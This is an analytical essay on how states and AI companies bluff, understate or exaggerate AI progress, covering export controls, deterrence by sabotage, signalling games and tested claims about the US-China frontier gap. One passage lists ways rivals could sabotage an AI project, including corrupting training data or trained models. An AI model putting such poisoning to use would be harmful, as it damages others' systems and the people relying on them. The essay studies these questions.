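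A country under chip export restrictions could claim that it doesn't need foreign chips, but a country that did need them could say the same. Refusing chips that a seller offers is more convincing, because a country that needed them would lose more by refusing. A dependent country might still refuse for a few months if it thought this would end the restrictions, so a refusal wouldn't prove that a country can do without them.

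A state may also want enemies to think that its AI weapons are better than they are. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that armies now prove such weapons in combat, notably in Ukraine, as well as on test ranges. Success in battle is hard to fake. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, uses formal models and historical cases to identify when it makes sense to reveal a secret capability in a crisis. Doing so can replace direct military action, reduce the risks of brinkmanship or make up for weakness on the battlefield. A state losing on the battlefield probably has the most reason to exaggerate.

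The public release of an AI model is the nearest equivalent of a rocket test. Anyone can try the model, so an exaggerated claim about it shouldn't last long. But like the Soviet tests of the 1950s, a release shows that a country can build something, not how much of it the country has. It reveals little about how many chips the country has to run its models, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect national power to depend on that number as well as on how capable the models are.

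### Reasons to understate

Export controls can also give a country reason to look weak. If it still depends on foreign chips, it gains by understating its AI progress before any controls exist, so that the seller sees no danger in selling it chips. Once controls are in place, it gains by overstating its independence. It may then want to claim that its chips are good and its models are poor, but this is hard to do convincingly, because good models trained on its own chips would be the best evidence that the chips are good.

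A country that is ahead may keep quiet so that its rival doesn't speed up. Slantchev's model covers part of this, since the rival's effort depends on what it believes about its opponent's strength. But in his model, feigning weakness suits a strength that an enemy could counter at short notice, and a rival would need years to match a general lead in AI. Hiding such a lead can gain time, but there may never be a single battle in which to use the surprise.

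The feint fits cyber capabilities much better. A model that finds flaws in software gives its owner a way into an enemy's computers until the enemy repairs them, and announcing the flaws would prompt those repairs. Green and Long's advice to consider how easily a rival could counter a capability therefore applies. Hendrycks and colleagues note that engineers update a browser such as Chrome often but may leave flaws in critical infrastructure for years or even decades, partly because those systems have to keep running. A state that revealed a way into a browser would soon lose it, but a state might threaten a power grid openly and still be able to carry out the threat.

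### Sabotage of a bid for dominance

A rival might also try to stop a leading AI project before it succeeds. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that governments should expect this.

Their argument starts from the possibility of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that alone controlled such a system might be able to disable its rivals' weapons and dictate terms to them. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals have reason to prevent both outcomes, so a state that seeks a monopoly should expect them to disable its project first. If all sides understand this, none will try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and they think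 it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

Rivals could choose from a range of measures:

- Spies could find out what a project is doing.
- Insiders or hackers could corrupt its training data, or the trained model, so that it performs poorly.
- Open cyberattacks could disable the cooling or power supply of its data centres, the buildings that house the chips.
- As a last resort, missiles could destroy the data centres.

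Concealment would defeat this kind of deterrence, because nobody can sabotage a project they don't know about. Hendrycks and colleagues think concealment is impractical. Satellites could easily spot a huge complex in the desert. Building it underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies could still read the staff's messages through a flaw in a phone or a chat program. Even a rumour that a state was fortifying its data centres could alarm its rivals, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states agree not to fortify them. They also suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules.

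This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show whether its computers are serving ordinary customers or training a dangerous model. A state could therefore hide its progress even if it couldn't hide its data centres. As in the earlier example of the secret weapons programme, a rival that was suspicious enough would attack a state that stayed silent. Firms that promise investors superintelligence within a few years give their country's rival even more reason to attack.

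Secrecy also causes trouble for the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, but they recommend some methods that the victim would find hard to detect. Training a model is unpredictable even without interference, which would help hide an attack. A government that blames a failure on bad luck learns nothing about its rival's ability to sabotage it, while one that discovers the method will block it. A state could advertise its general ability and keep its methods secret, but its rival might not believe it.

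In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down but doubt that it would last. If better monitoring and security made projects very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

### Would a nuclear power attack?

Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that AI would lead to preventive war. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to eliminate the rival's programme. And the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless.

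They don't rule it out, however. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do the same to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. They also worry that an AI race could turn a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, into a war.

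The doubters have some historical support. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it didn't attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues also discuss, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent. If so, a country that fell behind in AI could still deter an attack and would have less reason to start a war. But governments will act on their own beliefs, and they may not share his confidence. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* warns that if leaders think AI favours the attacker, each side will fear that waiting gives the other the advantage.

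These doubts apply mostly to open attacks. Covert sabotage takes fewer resources and is less likely to start a war, so a state with a valuable project still has reason to hide its progress. That reason grows stronger as the project nears success, which is also when outsiders most need to know about it.

### Promising not to abuse a lead

A leading state could instead try to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States might do this if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way in everything indefinitely. They are unsure that such an advantage is possible, but rivals might fear it anyway. Their game inverts one of Fearon's, in which a defender tries to show that it would fight if challenged. In Patell and Guest's game, a leading state tries to show that it would not use its lead to threaten its rivals'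 survival.

1. The leading state, which may be restrained or aggressive, sends a signal. Its rival does not know which type it is.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to launch a preventive war. If it does, both sides lose and the game ends.
3. If the rival waits, the leading state gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to dominate the rival.

Suppose war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.2, and being dominated would reduce the rival's payoff by 0.6. Dominating the rival is worth 0.5 to the leading state if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. If the rival were sure that the leading state was aggressive, it would attack. The four kinds of signal come from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021).

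| Signal | When the leading state pays | Example | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it dominates its rival | A public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty | Can prevent war if the penalty is at least 0.5 |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI systems obey rules | Cannot show which type the state is |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same research | Cannot show which type the state is |
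| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the payment if it keeps its promise | AI chips held in another country | Can prevent war if the payment is at least 0.5 |

Tying hands works here through a pooling equilibrium, in which both types of state make the same promise. The rival still holds back because, with a penalty of 0.6, for example, even an aggressive state would be worse off breaking the promise. The promise can reveal the state's type only if an aggressive state would rather fight at once than gain an advantage and leave it unused, perhaps because it fears that its rival will catch up.

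Sunk costs fail as a signal of restraint because an aggressive state is more willing to bear them than a restrained one. In the earlier example of mobilisation, a weak state lost more than a strong one by mobilising. Here an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one by calming its rival, since it avoids a war and keeps its chance to dominate. To discourage an aggressive state from copying the signal, the sunk cost would have to exceed 0.7, the sum of the 0.5 it hopes to gain and the 0.2 it would lose in a war. A restrained state would not accept a loss of 0.7 to avoid a war that reduces its payoff by only 0.2.

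Even signals that can work may carry too small a penalty. Patell and Guest point out that a penalty that looks large today could be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments would have little power to punish a state that dominated them. Chips held abroad give the host country something to seize, but a state strong enough to dominate its rival might be able to take them back.

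Leaders and their aims can also change. Patell and Guest calculate that the rival should attack if the chance of a restrained state turning aggressive exceeds the cost of war divided by the loss from being dominated. In this example, that threshold is one-third. They seem to be wrong to apply this to the tying-hands equilibrium, because the penalty there already restrains an aggressive state. The worry is justified if a later government might value domination more than it fears the penalty, for example at 0.8 when the penalty is 0.6.

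Their conclusion is more hopeful when the rival is uncertain about more than the leading state's intentions. Suppose the rival sees an 80 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would abuse it. The chance of being dominated is about 34 per cent, just enough to justify an attack. If reassurance lowers the chance of abuse to 50 per cent, the chance of being dominated drops to 28 per cent and the rival waits. But if American leaders then boast so convincingly that the rival raises the chance of the United States getting the advantage to 90 per cent, the chance of being dominated rises to 36 per cent, and the rival again has reason to attack even though its view of American intentions has not changed.

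Attempts to reassure rivals can reveal strength. Patell and Guest suggest, among other measures, giving Congress more oversight of secret weapons derived from AI. They acknowledge that this could lead rivals to think such weapons were coming, but they expect the benefit to outweigh the danger. If the United States promised not to build dangerous systems, it would face the problem Iraq had in proving that it had disarmed. It would have to show that its known systems were harmless and that it had no secret ones.

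### Many speakers for one country

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for Georgetown University's research centre CSET, had already applied Quek's four mechanisms to AI. It counted public commitments to test models as tying hands, and tools for tracking AI chips in data centres as an installment cost. Such measures may show that a government takes testing seriously. But Patell and Guest's results imply that payments a state makes regardless of what it does later can't prove that it would leave a decisive advantage unused.

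The brief also argued that governments must choose how and through which channels to reveal a capability, not just whether to reveal it. Signals sent at the same time can support or contradict each other. If public officials and company executives say compatible things, a commitment becomes more believable. But firms lead much of the work on AI, and CSET warned that their interests may differ from those of their home countries.

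The bargaining models all treat a state as one speaker with one aim, but a company seeking investment may announce that it is close to superintelligence while diplomats are telling a rival not to worry. Suppose the announcement brings the company $1 billion but adds one percentage point to the chance of an attack that would cost the country $500 billion. The expected damage to the country is $5 billion, but the company still has reason to make the announcement unless it would bear more than a fifth of the damage.

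A rival may not distinguish between what companies say and what governments say. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 study by Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as evidence of American state power, even though DeepMind was based in London.

A country where many companies speak publicly about their AI will find it hard to feign weakness, since all its leading firms would have to stay quiet. It can bluff by accident, because a rival may mistake a company's advertising for an official claim. Exaggerated claims may also lead the rival to dismiss true ones. A government that controls its firms more tightly can keep to one message, but its rivals then have more reason to treat everything those firms say as official.

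A listener can still learn something by asking what each speaker wants. An American chip company that wants to sell to China gains by saying that export controls don't work. An AI developer that wants subsidies or lighter regulation gains by saying that Chinese models are close behind. An admission that weakens the speaker's own position is more credible, as in Trager's model of disputes over two issues.

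### Overstating a rival's progress

Exaggerating a rival's strength is neither a bluff nor a feint, because the speaker isn't hiding or revealing private information about its own power. The intended audience is usually domestic. The rival already knows how strong it is, but it learns that others think it is strong.

| Claim about AI | What the speaker may gain | What may follow if people believe it |
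|---|---|---|
| Our country is stronger than it really is | Investment, allies, better terms on chips | The rival spends more or turns to sabotage |
| Our country is weaker than it really is | Looser export controls, less suspicion | Investors and allies go elsewhere |
| The rival is stronger than it really is | Public money, lighter regulation at home | A race, or tighter controls on the rival |
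| The rival is weaker than it really is | Support for existing policy, such as export controls | The country fails to prepare |

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental tasks as well as the most competent people. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American talk of a race could help start one. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that China would respond to an American Manhattan Project for AI with hostile countermeasures.

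People who overstate a rival's progress may believe what they say, as some Americans did during the missile gap controversy. The rival may welcome the exaggeration, as Khrushchev did. If it fears sabotage or export controls, it will want to correct the mistake, but nobody may believe its denials.

### Does anyone pay for being wrong?

In Sartori's model, an attack soon exposes a false threat, but claims about AI progress rarely face such a test. A country can be "ahead" in models, chips or military use of AI, so a speaker whose claim fails on one measure can point to another. By the time a forecast proves wrong, the official who made it may have left office, or the firm that made it may have spent its investors' money.

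Overstating a rival's strength seems safer for an official than understating it. Kennedy won the presidency in 1960 after warning of a missile gap, and the Air Force got many more missiles. An official who understates a rival and is then caught unprepared can expect much more blame than one who overstates, so a cautious official has reason to overstate.

When exaggerating one's own progress backfires, it is usually because others believe the claim. A convincing boast can lead other countries to tighten export controls, speed up their own AI work or resort to sabotage. These risks may deter a government even if it doesn't care about honesty, but they do little to deter a company when others would bear much of the harm. They also discourage true claims as much as false ones, so a rival can't take silence as a sign of little progress.

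Honesty would matter more under an agreement that required each country to declare its large data centres, as it does in arms inspections. But the penalty for a false declaration would fall on governments, because they sign such agreements, and companies could still exaggerate the capabilities of models that the agreement didn't cover.

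## What has been claimed about American and Chinese AI, and how it was checked

Since January 2025, companies, newspapers and government agencies have made many claims about the frontier gap, which is the estimated distance, in months or index points, between two countries' best AI models. Outsiders can check many of these claims by running the models themselves. A test can show that a claim was wrong but not that the speaker knew it was, so public evidence rarely settles whether someone meant to deceive, and none of the claims described here has been proven to be a lie.

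### DeepSeek's cost and its chips

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. In a technical report a month earlier, DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on, at about $5.6 million. American companies were spending tens of millions, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment. The chip company Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

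Critics suspected that DeepSeek had understated its spending to make its engineers look better. DeepSeek had calculated the figure by multiplying 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and had said in its report that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people repeated the number without that qualification. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory of 8 September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI said the figure was misleading because it also left out the cost of data that DeepSeek had extracted from American models. If they are right, DeepSeek concealed a real cost, but so far this is an allegation.

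DeepSeek's hardware is also in dispute. In the week of the R1 release, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told CNBC that his understanding was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which American rules barred from sale to China. Nvidia later said that DeepSeek had used H800s, a weaker chip, and had acquired them lawfully. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3. Wang and DeepSeek could both be right, since a company can own many more chips than it uses for one training run. Hiding chips would make a company look poorer in hardware and better at engineering, so it would feign weakness and bluff strength at the same time. Wang's claim is also an allegation, and no public count of DeepSeek's chips confirms or refutes it.

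### What government testers found

Most official American figures on how far Chinese AI lags come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that tests AI models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost and security. Two months later CAISI (2025) judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, the most capable Chinese model yet, though still behind the leading American ones.

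In April 2026 DeepSeek presented its next major model, V4 Pro, as about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, American models that were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks (standard, scored sets of tasks) and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to the list of benchmarks before it saw the results. Two of the nine used unpublished tasks, so a developer was unlikely to have trained on the answers.

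CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public science test, which makes it unlikely that DeepSeek invented its numbers. DeepSeek probably published scores from the tests on which V4 Pro did well. CAISI's results show that those tests made the model look stronger than it is, but not that DeepSeek meant to mislead anyone, since companies routinely advertise their best scores.

A similar disagreement followed in June, when the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability on par with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability on par with Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, in which a model rewrites software in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61. Z.ai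 had a strong motive to exaggerate, because it had listed its shares in January and its market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion by July. Again, the test shows an overstatement, which may or may not have been deliberate.

American officials also have reasons to misstate the gap in either direction. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, argued against slowing American companies down by saying the United States was "only six to nine months ahead". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

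I see little sign of one in the numbers.

In the same report, CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model, on five of seven benchmarks, a result unfavorable to American companies. Other testers find broadly similar lags. The UK's AI Security Institute compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed ones. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the institute's finding that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. If CAISI is understating Chinese ability, it is probably by a few months at most.

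The testers disagree more about how the gap is changing. The Decoder read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, while an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis showed a steady one. The British institute's estimate, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, had since shrunk.

### From "erased" to nine months behind

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. The headline was based mainly on rankings by Arena, a site where people vote to compare models. In those rankings, Kimi K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which means building the part of a website or program that users see.

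Kimi K3 did less well in other tests. British and American government testers gave it initial access to a simulated, deliberately vulnerable company network, and it completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Chinese models had stayed behind American ones in hacking ability since early 2025. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Axios based too broad a headline on a narrow result, but nothing suggests dishonesty.

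Over the same months, the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence tracked the gap between American and Chinese AI as a percentage. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the gap had averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, then fell to 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. On 5 October the firm put it at 3 per cent. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* gives the underlying scores from a benchmark called LiveBench. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or about 3 per cent of the higher score. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

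*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published on 9 October by the state-owned newspaper China Daily, repeated the 3 per cent figure and credited it correctly. It also quoted Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, as saying that the gap was now two to three months, which is shorter than any of the tested estimates. A Chinese state newspaper has an obvious interest in the smallest available number, but choosing a favourable number is very different from inventing one, and deception here is possible but not established.

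By 27 November news coverage had reversed. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, estimated that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. It started from an estimate of three to six months that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had published in September, then pointed to tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and to new defences against copying. The article names no source for the nine-month figure, which is a projection and not a measurement of the gap in November. The projection may prove right, since CAISI had already measured a gap of eight months in the spring.

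### Why 3 per cent and nine months can describe the same gap

A percentage comparing two scores on the same tests depends heavily on how hard those tests are. CAISI's statistical method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's. The table shows what this gap would look like on tests of different difficulty.

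| Tasks | Stronger model solves | Model 460 points behind solves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 99.9 per cent | 98.6 per cent | 1.3 points |
| Easy | 99 per cent | 88 per cent | 11 points |
| Moderate | 80 per cent | 22 per cent | 58 points |
| Very hard | 20 per cent | 2 per cent | 18 points |

Real tests mix easy and hard tasks, so actual scores follow this pattern only loosely. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both scored 96 per cent on one set of school competition mathematics, but on CAISI's unpublished programming test GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 Pro 44. Someone could make the gap look small or large, without saying anything false, by choosing which result to cite.

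In late November Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks into one index, gave 65 points to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. That is a gap of 28 per cent, whereas Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at 3 per cent seven weeks earlier. Newer American models and a recent change in the index's tests explain part of the difference between the two estimates, but much of it probably arises because they used different tests. Small choices in how a model is tested also affect its scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied.

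The gap in months is the time since an American model first reached the level of the best Chinese one. The research institute Epoch AI measures this lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The lag for a given gap in points depends on how fast models improve. If the American frontier gains 10 points a month, an 80-point gap is eight months, and if it gains 20 points a month, the same gap is four. The gap in points can therefore grow while the lag in months stays steady, which may explain part of the disagreement about the trend.

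A lag in months is also a poor guide to what would happen if American companies slowed down. Suppose both countries gain 10 points a month and China is 60 points behind. If American progress stopped, China would catch up in six months. Until then, a tester who measured the lag each month by the age of the American model that China had just matched would still find a lag of six months. Officials who talk of a lead usually mean the time China would need to reach today's American level. That is a forecast that depends on how many chips Chinese companies can get and how much they can learn from American models.

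### Copied answers

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies commonly distill their own models, but the terms of American services forbid rivals from distilling theirs. In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American models. The agencies said the companies used intermediaries to hide their activity, the Chinese government was probably aware of it, and distillation was the core of Chinese AI development.

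If so, Chinese benchmark scores overstate what Chinese companies could do alone. The scores would still accurately measure what the models can do, because a copied hacking skill works as well as an original one. But a company that depends on copying will find it hard to overtake the models it copies, and it will fall behind if American companies stop the copying.

Some of the advisory's claims are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The list may include later updates of V3, though these would also fall outside the stated period. The agencies also say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 in mid-July, so Moonshot had at most about six weeks, which is tight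 but possible if it used the data only in the last stage of training. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but outsiders can't check it because the evidence would be in the American companies' account records.

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that also found much of China's "apparent progress" rested on capabilities extracted from American models. Part of its evidence is in a classified annex. Several leading Chinese companies deny the accusation, according to Tom's Hardware. If Chinese progress slowed after American companies improved their defences, that would support the agencies' claim, and there is some sign of a slowdown in the reports of late November. But Washington also tightened the rules on rented chips that autumn, so nobody can yet tell which measure caused any slowdown.

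The advisory also openly recommends deception, advising American companies to "subtly alter responses" to customers they suspect of distillation so that the copied data is worth less. This is close to feigning weakness, because the American model would look worse to a rival than it is. The agencies say Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

| Date | Claim | Suspected misstatement | Check | Deception |
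|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek's V3 cost about $5.6 million to train | Cost too low | Report disclosed some omissions; agencies allege another | Alleged |
| January 2025 | Wang: DeepSeek has 50,000 restricted chips | DeepSeek hides chips, or Wang exaggerates | Nvidia disputed it; no public count | Alleged |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek: V4 Pro matches American models two months old | Chinese strength too high | CAISI measured eight months | Only possible |
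| May 2026 | CAISI: China is eight months behind | Chinese strength too low | British tests gave four to seven months | Only possible |
| June 2026 | Z.ai: GLM-5.2 codes better than Opus 4.7 | Chinese strength too high | CAISI found it weaker than Opus 4.6 on an unpublished test | Only possible |
| July 2026 | Axios: China has erased the American lead | Chinese strength too high | Government hacking tests; later rankings | Only possible |
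| September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI: Chinese AI depends on distillation | Chinese firms hide copying, or agencies exaggerate it | Evidence not public | Alleged |
| October 2026 | China Daily: the gap is about 3 per cent | Chinese strength too high | True of LiveBench; other tests show more | Only possible |
| November 2026 | House Homeland Security Committee: much Chinese progress is extracted | Same as for the agencies | Partly classified | Alleged |
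| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware: the gap may reach nine months | Chinese strength too low | Projection without a named source | Only possible |

### What outside tests miss

CAISI's May comparison covered only publicly released models, so the gap it found depends partly on how long companies wait before releasing them. If American companies held a finished model for three months and Chinese companies for one, a seven-month gap between release dates would mean a nine-month gap between the companies' best internal models. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual delays. The British comparison also leaves out closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 4.

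A Chinese company could feign weakness by keeping its best model to itself, but Z.ai's share price and Moonshot's sudden fame show how much a company can gain by displaying its full strength. Government laboratories have no shareholders to impress, so if China has a hidden lead, it is more likely to be there.

Tests of a model also don't measure a country's computing power. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much as China, so even with equally good models it could run about 16 times as many copies, for instance to search for flaws in software.

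Government use is even harder to observe. The House report has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese army's cyber force, and the committee warned that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. CAISI's method also widens the gap in one respect, because CAISI switched off some of the safeguards on American models to measure their full ability. A hacker using the public versions would get less help than the scores suggest, while anyone who downloads an open-weight Chinese model can remove its safeguards.

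### Fear of an advantage nobody can see

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues that benchmarks have little influence on how Americans judge the race. She points out that the Epoch index has consistently shown China well behind, yet people in Washington keep saying that it is catching up or about to win. On a visit there, she asked how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She thinks many Americans fear that China has a secret advantage the tests don't capture, and that this fear makes them believe selective evidence.

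She examines six supposed Chinese advantages. Three are inputs to AI development (talent, electricity and data), and three come after it (commercial success, the use of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy). China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Some prominent researchers have gone back to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. In her view, people mistake ambitions for achievements and treat single examples as typical.

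Evidence about public models and known resources can't rule out a secret model, as the Americans who doubted the missile gap found. But a secret model would need chips. If one leading American training run took 3 per cent of the country's computing power, an equal run would take nearly half of China's, on the 16-to-1 estimate. That would be difficult to hide, but less so than the ratio suggests, because distillation reduces the computing a company needs, and a count of chips inside China would miss the chips that Chinese firms have rented in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Qian's argument is therefore strong against a large hidden lead, but weaker against the possibility that China is a few months closer than it looks.

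Her account also explains why better tests might not calm anyone. Someone who thinks the benchmarks miss what matters can take a large measured gap as a sign that China is hiding something, and a small one as confirmation that China is winning.

### When restraint looks like a trick

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down for safety. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and he urged tighter controls on chips and distillation to keep that lead as large as possible.

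Chinese commentators saw American talk of slowing AI as a way to hold China back. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reprints an article from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, in which the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that no company would really slow down and that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a cover for companies whose investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead. The article attributes American anxiety partly to a Stanford University finding that the gap between American and Chinese AI had narrowed to 2.7 per cent. The small gap is thus treated in Beijing as evidence that American warnings are insincere, though it is also used in Washington as a reason not to heed them.

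Amodei said openly that he wanted to preserve the American lead, so that part of the accusation needs no proof. The commentators also allege that the safety concern is a pretext, but they support this only by pointing to what American companies would gain, which does not establish deception. Chinese officials do take some of the dangers seriously. That same month the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that models such as Claude and GPT could make it easier to find and exploit flaws in software.

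The logic of costly signals still makes the suspicion reasonable. A company that cared only about staying ahead of China could make the same proposal, since a slowdown that preserves the lead would not weaken the United States relative to China. An offer to relax chip controls in return for Chinese restraint would be much more convincing, because a government that cared only about its lead would be reluctant to make it. But relaxing the controls would also shrink the lead that, according to Amodei, makes slowing down possible.
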